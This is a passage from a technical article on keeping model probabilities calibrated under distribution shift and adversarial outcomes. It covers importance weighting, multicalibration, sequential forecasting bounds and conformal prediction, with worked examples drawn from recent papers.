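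The Gaussian-process layer did best under heavy cloud, where it roughly halved the gap between average confidence and accuracy. But it tripled the ECE on clean images, from about 0.036 to 0.108, and needed considerable tuning to work. An operator whose images are mostly clear would probably lose more than they gained.

The features may explain why changing the last layer achieves so little. Under corruption, the satellite encoders' features stayed more similar to the originals than the other encoders' did (0.82 versus 0.61 on a scale where 1 means the same geometry). The satellite encoders also made more than twice as many confident errors on heavily altered images. This is only a correlation, and one satellite encoder, Panopticon, had stable features but was the least overconfident model in the study.

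An operator also can't avoid the problem by choosing the model that is best calibrated on clean images. The encoders' calibration on clean images was almost unrelated to their calibration at the third level of cloud (rank correlation 0.07).

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training puts the disturbance into the training data. For each training image $x$ with label $y$, the algorithm searches for the small change $\delta$ that most increases the model's loss $L$, and then updates the model on the changed image. It is looking for model weights $\theta$ that solve

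$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\right],$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed.

Adversarial training aims to keep the answers right under attack, and any benefit to calibration is indirect. The model learns probabilities that suit the worst version of each image, so they can be wrong for ordinary images. This fits the earlier ImageNet result, where the adversarially trained model was better calibrated only under attack. The protection also covers only changes of the kind and size used in training. It doesn't extend to a cloud, which changes an image far more than an $\varepsilon$ of a few brightness steps, or to a new base rate, which doesn't change the images.

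### Importance weighting

An operator who has unlabelled inputs from the new setting can use them to reweight the old labelled cases. Let $p(x)$ be the frequency of input $x$ in the old data and $q(x)$ its frequency in the new. Importance weighting gives each old case the weight $w(x) = q(x)/p(x)$. For any quantity $F$ that depends on the input and its label, such as whether the model's answer was right, the weighted average over the old data equals the plain average over the new:

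$$\mathbb{E}_p[w(x)F(x,y)] = \sum_x p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\mathbb{E}[F \mid x] = \mathbb{E}_q[F(x,y)].$$

The plant app gave sharp and blurry photos the same confidence of 0.7, though it was right on 90% of the sharp ones and 50% of the blurry ones. The two kinds were equally common at first, but in winter 90% of the photos in this group were blurry. The weights are $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$ for sharp photos and $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$ for blurry ones. The weighted accuracy is $0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 1.8 \times 0.5 = 0.54$, which equals the winter accuracy. The operator can therefore replace 0.7 with 0.54 without any labels from winter.

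In its review of the method, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) states two assumptions that the calculation depends on. The change must be a pure covariate shift, and the old data must cover every kind of input that occurs in the new setting. Underwater photos break the second assumption because $p(x)$ is zero for them, which leaves the weight undefined.

In practice the operator has to estimate the weights, often by training a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. Roth's draft textbook, *Uncertain*, proves that the resulting average is off by at most the average error in the weights times the largest possible size of $F$. If $F$ lies between 0 and 1 and the weights are off by 0.1 on average, the estimated accuracy could be wrong by up to 0.1. The estimates can also fail when old and new inputs are very easy to tell apart.

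Weighting can greatly reduce the effective sample size, even when the weights are exact. If one kind of photo makes up 1% of 1,000 old labelled cases but half of the new inputs, those ten photos get a weight of 50 each and account for half of the total weight. The usual formula for effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, gives about 40, so the estimate is roughly as noisy as one from 40 labelled new inputs.

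### Multicalibration

Importance weighting must be redone for every new mix of inputs, whereas multicalibration can prepare a model for many mixes at once. It requires that, for every group $g$ and every score $v$, the outcome occurs with frequency $v$ among the cases in $g$ that receive the score $v$.

One way to do this is to patch an existing model. An algorithm searches the labelled data for a group and a score where the observed frequency differs from the score, changes the score of those cases to the observed frequency, and repeats. For the plant app, it would find that identifications from blurry photos with a score of 0.7 are right only half the time and lower their score to 0.5, then raise the score for sharp photos from 0.7 to 0.9. Roth shows that removing an average gap of $\Delta$ lowers the squared error on the affected cases by $\Delta^2$. Here each patch affects half the photos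 and removes a gap of 0.2, so it lowers the overall Brier score by $0.5 \times 0.04 = 0.02$. The Brier score starts at 1 or less and cannot go below 0, so if every patch lowers it by at least 0.001, the process must end within 1,000 patches.

The patched app stays calibrated in winter whatever the share of blurry photos. The same holds for any covariate shift whose weights the groups can express, meaning that $w(x)$ is a sum of fixed amounts $c_g$, one for each group that contains $x$. For every score $v$ of the model $f$, and with $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equal to 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise,

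$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[(y-v)\,\mathbf{1}[f(x)=v]\big] = \sum_g c_g\, \mathbb{E}_p\big[(y-v)\,\mathbf{1}[f(x)=v,\ x \in g]\big] = 0.$$

The first step is importance weighting. The second holds because multicalibration makes every term in the sum zero, so the developer never had to know the $c_g$. Roth proves a more general version in which arbitrary functions of the input replace groups.

Real models are only approximately multicalibrated, and a shift can magnify the errors that remain. If each group contributes an error of at most $\alpha$ on the old data, the ECE on the new data is at most $\alpha \sum_g |c_g|$. For the plant app in winter, this bound is $2\alpha$. If a group grows from 1% of the data to half, its error can be multiplied by 50, so a rare group needs many labelled cases for the guarantee to be useful.

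The developer also has to choose the groups in advance, and as Gopalan and Hu note, the available data and computing power limit the choice. Suppose the blurry photos include equal numbers of moving plants, where the app is right 70% of the time, and dark scenes, where it is right 30% of the time. The score of 0.5 is correct for blurry photos as a whole. If all the blurry photos in winter are dark scenes, accuracy on them falls to 30% while the score stays at 0.5, so dividing photos into sharp and blurry does not keep the score calibrated.

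The method does not work under concept shift, because the scores in every group match the old right answers. The theorem also does not cover label shift, which usually changes the probability of a label given the input, as it did for the flu patients. That change cannot be detected in last year's data, however the patients are grouped.

### A bound that uses unlabelled inputs

Recent theory separates the part of the damage that unlabelled data can reveal from the part that they can't. It builds on multiaccuracy, a weaker condition than multicalibration, which requires a model's errors to average out to zero within each group without checking each score separately. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, adapts the idea to models that answer yes or no. Take a family of simple rules $f$, such as linear classifiers. The shift multiaccuracy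 error of a model $h$ is

$$S(h) = \sup_f \Big( P_{\text{new}}[h(x) \ne f(x)] - P_{\text{old}}[y \ne f(x)] \Big).$$

This quantity is small if, for every rule, $h$ disagrees with the rule on new inputs no more often than the rule was wrong on the old labelled data. An operator can estimate the quantity from that data and new unlabelled inputs.

On a new case, $h$ can be wrong only if $f$ is wrong or $h$ disagrees with $f$. Therefore

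$$P_{\text{new}}[y \ne h(x)] \le P_{\text{new}}[y \ne f(x)] + P_{\text{old}}[y \ne f(x)] + S(h).$$

This is true for every rule, including the one with the smallest total error $\lambda$ across the old and new data. The new error rate of $h$ is therefore at most $\lambda + S(h)$.

A standard earlier bound on the model's error on new data adds up its error on the old data, $\lambda$, and a measure of how much the inputs have changed. Stavropoulos shows that training for multiaccuracy removes the old error from this bound, apart from a small tolerance. If the best simple rule gets 10% of the old cases wrong, this lowers the bound by 10 percentage points.

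In general, nobody can estimate $\lambda$ without new labels. Suppose 20% of the messages to the shop that cut its return period from 60 days to 30 concern items bought between 30 and 60 days ago. Any rule that handles one of these messages correctly under the old policy handles it wrongly under the new one, so $\lambda$ is at least 0.2. The bound also limits only the number of wrong answers, so a model could satisfy it and still be badly calibrated.

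### What a few new labels buy

A random sample of $n$ labelled cases estimates the frequency $p$ of an outcome with a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is at most about 0.07 for 50 labels and 0.035 for 200. Fifty labels are therefore enough to detect that a model's probabilities are 30 points too high on average, but an error of 5 points can easily go undetected.

Lee, Sha and colleagues (*MedJev*, 2026) adapted an open model that works like Jev to medical text and had it estimate each hospital patient's risk of dying during their stay. It ranked patients very well, with an AUROC of 0.926, but its average estimate was 31.2% when only 2.6% of patients died. Platt scaling with 50 labelled patients cut the ECE from 0.286 to about 0.03. With 200 labels, the ECE was between 0.014 and 0.064 across all the yes-or-no tasks.

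An ECE of 0.03 is not a strong result here, because giving every patient a 0% risk of death would produce an ECE of 0.026. Fifty random patients include only 1.3 deaths on average, and about a quarter of such samples include none. A sample that small can be enough to detect that the estimates are far too high, but it provides little information about which patients are at 5% risk and which at 50%. In the main results, recalibration reached an ECE of 0.007.

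*Fear Is Not Always Fear* (2026), which moved emotion classifiers between datasets, found the same dependence on rare labels. On one dataset, XED, about 50 random labels did nearly as well as the full set. Another, GoEmotions, needed larger random samples because small ones often contained no positive cases, but 25 labels were nearly enough when the sample was guaranteed to include both positive and negative cases. On a third, BRIGHTER, more labels barely helped. If the outcome is rare, an operator could label extra high-scoring cases, then give them less weight so that the sample still reflects the true base rate.

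The labels used for recalibration generally have to come from the task the model will perform. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) measured an ECE of 0.020 for Jev on Portuguese requests from the MASSIVE dataset and 0.171 on financial tweets, and it recommends fitting a temperature on a few hundred local labels. A temperature fitted on a different task can make calibration worse. When Lee and colleagues fitted one on medical exam questions and applied it to diagnoses from case reports, the ECE rose from 0.071 to 0.112.

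Labels collected before a shift are still useful if the task stays the same and only the base rates change. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, simulated 50 moderate label shifts on each of five datasets. They first tried a correction that needs no labels, which estimates the new share of each label from the model's scores, adjusts the scores for those shares, and repeats until the numbers settle. This lowered Jev's ECE by 2.7 points on financial sentiment and 1.8 points on hate speech, the two datasets where Jev was initially worst calibrated. Recalibrating on labelled data from before the shift lowered ECE much further. Most of Jev's calibration error predated the shift, so correcting it before launch still helped afterwards.

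Adjusting a model with new labels can also reduce its accuracy. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) tested a classifier that decides when a video model has seen enough of a clip to answer. On an outside benchmark, the classifier's ECE was 0.81, and its accuracy was 14% at the old threshold but 87% at a threshold chosen for the new data. Labels helped in this way only when the base rate had changed. When it had not, adjusting the classifier with the same number of labels slightly reduced its accuracy, perhaps because the adjustment mostly fitted noise.

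A company that asks one model hundreds of different questions can share labels between them. Li and Yang (2026), in *Recalibrating Many Questions with Few Labels*, work out how much this helps, measured by the Brier score in excess of ideal recalibration. With 16 labels for one question and no other information, the excess is on the order of 0.16. With 300 such questions, the company can learn the general shape of the correction from all 4,800 labels, and error in that shape adds about 0.0035 to the excess. Each question then needs only its own upward or downward adjustment, which adds at most about 0.06, provided the questions otherwise share the same shape. These figures ignore constant factors, but they suggest fitting one correction curve to all the questions and using each question's own labels only to shift it.

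## What can be guaranteed when an adversary chooses the outcomes?

A correction fitted on 50 or 500 labels lasts only until the data change again. If an operator learns the true outcome after every forecast, some methods keep the forecasts calibrated in the long run, even when an adversary picks every outcome to spoil the calibration. These methods assume nothing about how the outcomes are generated, so they cover concept shift as well as the milder kinds.

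### The forecasting game

Researchers study this problem as a game over $T$ rounds. In each round, a forecaster announces a probability of rain, and at the same moment an adversary decides whether it will rain. Each then sees what the other did. The adversary knows the forecaster's method and the whole history, but not the current forecast.

Let $n(p)$ be the number of days with a forecast of $p$, and $r(p)$ the number of those days on which it rained. The total calibration error is

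$$\sum_p \big| r(p) - p\,n(p) \big|.$$

Dividing this total by $T$ gives the ECE, with a separate bin for every distinct forecast. The forecaster's goal is for the total to grow more slowly than $T$, so that the ECE shrinks towards zero.

If a forecaster follows a fixed rule, an adversary can always make the forecasts miscalibrated. *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2022) describes an adversary who works out each forecast from the rule and makes it rain exactly when that forecast is below 50%. Every day with a 30% forecast is then wet, a gap of 0.7 between the forecast and the frequency of rain, and every day with an 80% forecast is dry, a gap of 0.8. Every gap is at least 0.5, so the ECE is too. Oakes showed in the 1980s that no deterministic method is calibrated on every sequence, and *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) extends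 his argument.

### Randomising between neighbouring forecasts

In 1998 Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster who randomises can stay calibrated against any adversary. Later authors simplified the method a great deal. Foster and Hart give a version that needs only a record of past errors, and Roth proves a bound for a close variant:

1. Allow only the forecasts $0, 1/m, 2/m, \dots, 1$. For each value $x$, keep track of its average error $e(x)$, which is how often it rained on days with that forecast, minus $x$.
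2. If some value has an error of zero, forecast it. Otherwise find two neighbouring values, $c_1$ and the next one up, $c_2$, where it has rained too often at $c_1$ and too rarely at $c_2$. There must be such a pair, because it cannot rain on fewer than 0% of days or more than 100%.
3. Forecast $c_1$ with probability $q$ and $c_2$ with probability $1-q$, choosing $q$ so that $q\,e(c_1) + (1-q)\,e(c_2) = 0$.

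To see why this works, add up the squared errors $e(x)^2$, weighting each by the number of days it covers. If the forecast is $c$ and the outcome is $y$, this sum rises by at most $2e(c)(y-c)$, plus a term that shrinks as $c$ gets more use. Averaged over the forecaster's random choice, the main term is

$$2q\,e(c_1)(y-c_1) + 2(1-q)\,e(c_2)(y-c_2) = 2q\,e(c_1)(c_2-c_1) \le \frac{2}{m}.$$

The outcome $y$ has cancelled out, so the adversary's choice makes no difference to it.

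Suppose it has rained on 70% of the days with a forecast of 60%, and on 65% of the days with a forecast of 70%. The errors are $+0.10$ and $-0.05$, so the forecaster says 60% with probability 1/3 and 70% with probability 2/3. Rain tomorrow would worsen the record at 60% and improve the record at 70%, and a dry day would do the reverse. The main term is about 0.007 in either case.

Roth's bound gives a modest guarantee against any adversary. With a grid of around 400 values, the expected ECE is below 0.1 after a million rounds.

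The method doesn't use meteorological evidence. Foster and Hart call it "backcasting" because each forecast serves to repair the past record and gives no new information about tomorrow. The method also depends on keeping each forecast secret until the adversary has chosen the weather. The adversary may know that the two possible forecasts have probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, but not which one was drawn.

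### How fast the error can shrink

The classical guarantee is better than Roth's simple bound: a total error of order $T^{2/3}$, which is an average of about 0.01 after a million rounds. (All the averages at a million rounds that follow from rates like this one ignore constant factors.)

A proof by Sergiu Hart shows where the exponent comes from. It starts with a forecaster who knows the adversary's true chance of rain each day and rounds it to the nearest of $m$ values. Rounding adds at most about $T/m$ to the total error. Luck adds more as $m$ grows. When a forecast is used $T/m$ times, the number of wet days differs from the expected number by roughly $\sqrt{T/m}$, and over $m$ forecasts that adds up to $\sqrt{mT}$. The two sources of error balance at $m = T^{1/3}$. For a million days that means 100 forecasts, each used 10,000 times and each off by about 100 days through luck, for a total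 of 10,000. The minimax theorem of game theory then shows that some forecaster without that knowledge can do equally well.

A forecaster can sometimes improve on this, but only by giving forecasts it knows are wrong. Qiao and Valiant (2020), in *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping*, give an example in which the weather is a coin flip for a third of the days, then certain rain for a third, then certain sun. If the forecaster says 50% during the coin flips, slightly more or fewer than half of those days will probably be wet. If fewer are, the forecaster can keep saying 50% at the start of the rainy stretch, despite knowing it will rain, until exactly half of the days with that forecast have been wet. This brings the calibration error to zero.

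Tricks like this make it hard to prove that a given amount of error is unavoidable. For two decades the best lower bound was $\sqrt{T}$, which comes from coin flips. Qiao and Valiant raised it to $T^{0.528}$ with an adversary who avoids the repairs. If it has rained more often than forecast, this adversary raises the chance of rain, so repeating the old forecast adds to the surplus. Once the total error is large, the adversary can make the remaining days all wet or all dry, so that at least half of the error stays.

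### The sign-preservation game

Qiao and Valiant reduced the contest between forecaster and adversary to a board game. In *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, Dagan, Golowich and colleagues (2024) showed that a slightly modified version of the game yields better strategies for both.

The board is a row of $n$ empty cells. In each round one player, the pointer, picks an empty cell, and the other, the labeler, puts a plus or minus in it. Before doing so, the labeler may erase any minuses to the left of that cell and any pluses to its right. The pointer can pick erased cells again. The pointer wants as many signs as possible left at the end, and the labeler wants as few as possible.

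Each cell stands for a probability, from low on the left to high on the right, and each sign stands for an error that the forecaster has not yet repaired. A plus at 70% means that it rained on more than 70% of the days with that forecast. If the adversary moves to a 40% chance of rain, the forecaster can say 70% on some of those days until the surplus is gone, which is why a move to the left lets the labeler erase pluses.

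A pointer can protect every sign by starting in the middle, then moving to the right after a plus and to the left after a minus. But each move halves the remaining space, so on a board of 1,000 cells this strategy runs out of cells after about ten signs. To keep more signs, the pointer has to return to cells it skipped, which puts earlier signs at risk.

If the pointer could keep a fixed fraction of $n$ signs in $n$ rounds, calibration error of about $T^{2/3}$ would be unavoidable. Dagan and colleagues proved that the labeler can always prevent the pointer from doing so. Their strategy repeatedly divides the board in half and uses the fact that a pointer who visits both halves keeps exposing signs to erasure. At most about $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ signs survive, for some small $\varepsilon$ that they did not calculate. This gives a forecaster with a total error of order $T^{2/3-\varepsilon/18}$,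 the first improvement on the 1998 rate. They also raised the lower bound to $T^{0.54389}$, using an adversary who fixes the whole sequence in advance.

Two results in 2026 made the improvement more concrete. Dagan and colleagues had shown that their forecaster exists only through the minimax argument, which gives no practical way to compute the forecasts. In July, *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) gave an algorithm whose running time is of order $T^{7/2}\log T$. This is efficient in the technical sense that the running time is polynomial, but a million rounds would still take on the order of $10^{22}$ steps. In October, *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) gave a better strategy for the labeler and the first explicit exponent below 2/3.

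| Result | Total error | Average after a million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Foster and Vohra, achievable | $T^{2/3}$ | 0.0100 |
| Dai and Fishelson, achievable | $T^{0.66295}$ | 0.0095 |
| Dagan and colleagues, unavoidable | $T^{0.54389}$ | 0.0018 |
| Qiao and Valiant, unavoidable | $T^{0.528}$ | 0.0015 |
| Coin flips, unavoidable | $T^{1/2}$ | 0.0010 |

The true rate lies between the second row and the third. The progress since 1998 hardly matters to an operator, because the constant factors would outweigh a change from 0.0100 to 0.0095. The older methods are also much simpler to run.

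### Smooth calibration

Part of the difficulty is that ECE is sensitive to tiny changes in a forecast. Suppose a forecaster alternates between 49.9% and 50%, and the adversary makes it rain on every 49.9% day and on no 50% day. The ECE is about 0.5, as bad as for any fixed rule in the game. But it rains on half of all days, so raising the 49.9% forecasts to 50% would reduce the ECE to zero.

Smooth calibration error removes this sensitivity by pooling nearby forecasts. It is

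$$\sup_f \sum_{t=1}^{T} f(p_t)(y_t - p_t),$$

where $f$ ranges over all functions with values between $-1$ and $1$ that change by no more than their input does. A closely related measure, distance to calibration, is the smallest total change to the forecasts that would make them perfectly calibrated.

A deterministic forecaster can succeed under these measures with a very short method. *An Elementary Predictor Obtaining $2\sqrt{T}+1$ Distance to Calibration* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) starts from an imaginary forecaster who sees each day's weather before forecasting it. Each day this forecaster finds two neighbouring grid values where it has so far rained more often than forecast at the lower one and less often than forecast at the upper one, then picks whichever is closer to the outcome. Rain leads to the upper value and a dry day to the lower one, so each new error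 has the opposite sign to the error already accumulated there. The total error at each grid value therefore never exceeds 1, and over the whole grid it is at most $m+1$.

A real forecaster can't wait for the outcome, but it can compute the same two values and announce either one. Its forecast differs from the imaginary forecaster's by at most $1/m$ per round, or $T/m$ in total. With $m = \sqrt{T}$, the distance to calibration is at most $2\sqrt{T}+1$, with no hidden constants. After a million rounds, that is at most 2,001, or about 0.002 per forecast.

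This guarantee holds even if the adversary sees the forecast before choosing the outcome, so it is a better fit for a deployed model whose users can read its scores before they act.

Until November 2026 nobody knew whether $\sqrt{T}$ was the best possible rate. *On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction* (Qiao and Zheng, 2024) showed that coin flips force almost no error, although they seem to force $\sqrt{T}$. A forecaster can cancel each excess of heads or tails by shading the next forecasts slightly above or below 50%, which adds very little error. The paper's best lower bound was $T^{1/3}$.

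*A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, 2026) closed the gap with an adversary who makes shading add to the error. After too many wet days, this adversary raises the chance of rain above 50%, so the forecaster has to forecast an even higher chance to cancel the surplus. After too few wet days, the same happens in reverse. The forecasts end up too high at the high end of the scale and too low at the low end, which increases the smooth calibration error. A forecaster who leaves the surplus alone does no better, because once the surplus reaches $\sqrt{T}/3$, the adversary makes it rain every day and the surplus can't shrink. Every forecaster therefore has an expected smooth calibration error of at least $\frac{9}{155}\sqrt{T}$, which settles the rate at $\sqrt{T}$. Ji and Gu developed part of the proof with GPT-6 Astra.

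### Calibration within groups

Multicalibration, which requires forecasts to be calibrated within every group at once, also has a sequential version. Existing algorithms achieve a total error of about $T^{2/3}$ in the worst group, and the number of groups barely affects it. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that no algorithm can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors.

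Each day the adversary tells the forecaster the true chance of rain. The proof needs only three groups of days: those when the forecast is well above that chance, those when it is well below, and those when it is close. Dishonest forecasts now add too much error, because the errors within each of the first two groups all go in the same direction and can't cancel. If the forecasts are honest, random error still accumulates in the third group at the familiar rate of $T^{2/3}$.

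Those groups depend on the forecast itself. If an operator instead has a small, fixed set of groups that depend only on the features of a case, multicalibration can achieve the same rate as ordinary calibration, because the operator can run a separate copy of an ordinary method for every combination of groups. However, ten overlapping groups could require 1,024 copies, and each copy would receive only a fraction of the data. If the number of groups grows with the length of the sequence, even as slowly as $\log^3 T$, the $T^{2/3}$ limit applies again.

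Most data are not adversarial, and *Instance-Adaptive Online Multicalibration* (Huang, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that has lower error when they aren't. It starts with one interval covering all probabilities and splits an interval in two only after using it so often that rounding adds more error than chance does. A stable environment therefore needs few distinct forecasts. Without groups, the total error over $T$ rounds is about $\sqrt{T}$ if the chance of rain never changes and $\sqrt{JT}$ if the sequence consists of $J$ stable stretches. After a million rounds, the average error is 0.001 for one stretch, 0.003 for ten, and 0.01 for a hundred, which is the same as the worst case. With groups, the error can be below the worst case even if the chance of rain changes daily, provided that simple features such as the season predict it and the groups capture the pattern.

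### What the guarantee is worth

All of these methods need to see outcomes, which many operators get late or have to pay for. Labelling only a sample of answers helps, but it increases the average error. If a company checks a random 1% of a million answers, the method runs for 10,000 rounds instead of a million, and the average error at the $T^{2/3}$ rate rises from about 0.01 to about 0.05.

Forecasts that meet the guarantee can also be of little use for any particular day. Dagan and colleagues describe a place where it rains every day in the first half of the period and never in the second. A forecaster who says 50% throughout is perfectly calibrated there, but as useless as the spam filter that scored every message 0.33. Huang and colleagues conclude that calibration alone guarantees "surprisingly little", and Roth's algorithm illustrates this, since it observes the features of each case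 but does not use them.

A good calibration record is therefore weak evidence of knowledge. Foster and Hart make a similar point about celebrated election and geopolitical forecasters. They argue that calibration on yes-or-no questions is unsurprising because hedging makes it so easy to achieve, and they note that people also judge forecasters by measures such as the Brier score.

Foster and Hart defend calibration because it lets other people use a forecast without studying the forecaster. A traveller who carries an umbrella when the forecast chance of rain is above some threshold can use the same threshold in any city with calibrated forecasts, and again on later visits. They describe a large online retailer whose sales forecasts were miscalibrated, so the purchasing team had learned to order more than forecast. When a more accurate and better calibrated model replaced the old one, the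 company lost money until the team unlearned the habit.

*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) proves that people who act on calibrated rain forecasts do at least as well, apart from a small error, as if they had known the overall frequency of rain in advance and acted on that every day. This holds whatever they stand to gain or lose. If it rained on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, the best action for a 70% chance of rain was also the best single action for those days, and the same is true at every other forecast. A forecaster who aims only for a good Brier score can't guarantee this for every user.

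I see two limits to this defence in the theorem itself. First, the benchmark is so low that a forecaster who always says 50% meets it in the half-wet, half-dry example. Second, calibration is more than the theorem requires. Kleinberg and colleagues give an algorithm that protects every decision maker with a total loss of order $\sqrt{T}$, but no algorithm can achieve that rate for calibration error measured by ECE.

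An operator who already has a useful model can avoid the low benchmark by treating the model's scores as groups. For the spam filter with three scores, the operator could run one copy of a sequential method for each score. Each copy would track how often messages with its score are really spam, even as that frequency changes. At the $T^{2/3}$ rate, splitting the messages equally among three copies multiplies the error bound by about 1.4. If spammers found a way to scramble the filter's scores, the forecasts would stay calibrated in the long run, but they might no longer separate spam from real mail.

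## Do prediction sets keep their coverage under shift and attack?

The sequential methods need the outcome after every forecast. Conformal prediction needs only one batch of labelled cases, but its guarantee is weaker. It gives a prediction set rather than a probability. The set lists possible answers and is meant to contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Coverage is how often the sets contain the true answer. The guarantee holds even for a badly calibrated model, as long as new cases resemble the labelled ones. After a shift, coverage can fall sharply, and the methods that restore it can make the sets much larger.

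### Split conformal prediction

The most common version, split conformal prediction, keeps some labelled cases out of training and uses them to set a threshold. Suppose the developer of the plant app has nine held-out labelled photos and wants 80% coverage.

1. Score each photo as 1 minus the probability that the app gives to the correct plant. Suppose the scores, in order, are 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.95.
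2. Multiply the target by the number of photos plus one, and round up if necessary. This gives 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth smallest score, 0.70.
3. For a new photo, include every plant that would score 0.70 or less, which means every plant with a probability of at least 0.30.

If the app gives a new photo a probability of 0.55 for rose, 0.32 for peony, 0.08 for camellia and very little for anything else, the set is rose and peony. If it gives rose 0.97, the set is rose alone.

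The guarantee comes from exchangeability, the assumption that the order of the data carries no information. If there are no ties, the new photo's score for its true plant is then equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth when combined with the nine old scores. The set contains the true plant exactly when the new score is among the eight smallest, which has a probability of 8/10. This argument doesn't require the app to be accurate. A poor app gets high scores on the labelled photos, so its threshold is high and its sets are large.

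The 80% is an average over all the calibration samples, or sets of labelled photos used to set the threshold, that the developer might have drawn. With only nine photos per sample, coverage has a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points from one sample to another. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, repeatedly drew samples of 1,000 calibration images from ImageNet and aimed for 90% coverage. Average coverage was 90.1%, but only 54.7% of the samples reached the target. Using a slightly higher rank for the threshold raised that share to 90.4%, while the average prediction set grew only from 1.8 to 2.0 of the 1,000 possible labels.

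### How far coverage can fall

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. "The set contains the truth" is one such event, so for any fixed threshold

$$P_{\text{new}}[Y \in C(X)] \ge P_{\text{old}}[Y \in C(X)] - \mathrm{TV}(P_{\text{old}}, P_{\text{new}}),$$

where $C(X)$ is the prediction set for input $X$. If $\alpha$ is the permitted miss rate, average coverage on the new data is therefore at least $1 - \alpha - \mathrm{TV}$.

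The bound holds for every kind of shift, including concept shift. When the shop cut its return period, the right answer changed for 20% of messages, so the distance was 0.2. If the sets for those messages contained only the old answer, coverage fell from 90% to 70%, the largest drop the bound allows. Other shifts lower coverage much less than the bound allows. When blurry photos go from half of the plant app's inputs to 90%, the distance is 0.4, so the bound allows coverage to fall from 90% to 50%. If the sets cover 98% of sharp photos and 82% of blurry ones, coverage falls only to 83.6%.

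Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, measured the loss of coverage in supply chain records from the COVID-19 pandemic. For each of eight tasks, Lee trained 50 models on data from before February 2020 to predict a detail such as an order's payment terms. Lee then used half of the records from February to July 2020 to set thresholds for 90% coverage, and tested the thresholds on the other half and on the records after July. These are the results for five of the tasks.

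| Task | Possible answers | Coverage, February to July | Coverage after July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 137 | 90.8% | 13.7% |
| Shipping conditions | 45 | 93.5% | 21.8% |
| Sales group | 459 | 83.6% | 12.4% |
| Shipping point | 69 | 91.2% | 72.7% |
| Sales office | 25 | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Across all eight tasks, coverage fell by 0.1 to 77.1 percentage points. In the three worst cases, the models became more confident as coverage fell, so their prediction sets shrank when they should have grown. The passage of time alone probably didn't cause the drops, since coverage fell by at most 2 points in a similar comparison using only data from 2018 and 2019.

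Lee found that coverage tended to fall most in models that relied heavily on a single feature. The correlation between this reliance and the drop in coverage was 0.83 across the eight tasks. For two of the worst tasks, the main feature was a sales document number, and almost none of the numbers in the training data reappeared in the test data. This is probably not the whole explanation, because new document numbers appear in every period, including the pre-pandemic years, when coverage barely fell.

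### Weighted conformal prediction

Weighted conformal prediction applies importance weighting to the threshold, so it too can correct for a pure covariate shift without new labels.

Suppose four of the nine plant photos were blurry, with scores of 0.15, 0.35, 0.70 and 0.95. In winter, each blurry photo has a weight of 1.8 and each sharp one a weight of 0.2, so the nine weights add up to 8.2. A new blurry photo brings the total to 10. The threshold is now the smallest score at which the running total of weights reaches 8, which is 80% of the total. The running total is 6.4 at a score of 0.70 and 8.2 at 0.95, so the threshold rises to 0.95. If the photo of the possible rose is blurry, its set now also includes camellia.

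The guarantee follows as before, except that the new score's chance of being any particular one of the ten is proportional to that one's weight. The guarantee weakens when the weights are estimates. In *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, Pournaderi (2026) cites a bound by Lei and Candès, under which average coverage then falls by at most half the average error in the weights.

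As in importance weighting, large weights shrink the effective sample size. Pournaderi gives an example in which a subgroup grows from 0.05% of the old data to about 1% of the new, so each of its members gets a weight of about 21. Under earlier guarantees that depend on the largest weight, the calibration set counts as 21 times smaller than it is. Pournaderi proves that the average weight among the most heavily weighted new cases matters most, where the share of cases included equals the permitted miss rate. For 95% coverage, these are the top 5%, whose average weight is 5.2, so the calibration set is in effect only about five times smaller.

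Weighting isn't enough if the inputs typical of each label have changed. Using the model's own top guesses as labels for the new inputs makes the threshold too low, because the top guess always gets the lowest score. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) replaced the guess with a random label whenever the model was too uncertain, which raises the threshold. They tested this on images with changed appearance and added noise, aiming for 80% coverage. The table gives coverage, with the average number of answers per set in brackets.

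| Images | Threshold from old labels | From the model's guesses | From partly random guesses | From true new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, strong noise | 24% (0.4) | 33% (0.8) | 53% (2.3) | 80% (5.5) |
| CIFAR-10, strong noise | 30% (0.8) | 29% (0.8) | 78% (4.8) | 80% (5.1) |
| CIFAR-100, mild noise | 75% (4.5) | 42% (0.8) | 93% (15.2) | 80% (5.8) |

An average below 1 means some sets are empty. Random labels helped a lot on CIFAR-10, but they left coverage 27 points short on MNIST and more than doubled set size on CIFAR-100. Without new labels, an operator can't tell which of these results to expect.

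### Adaptive conformal inference

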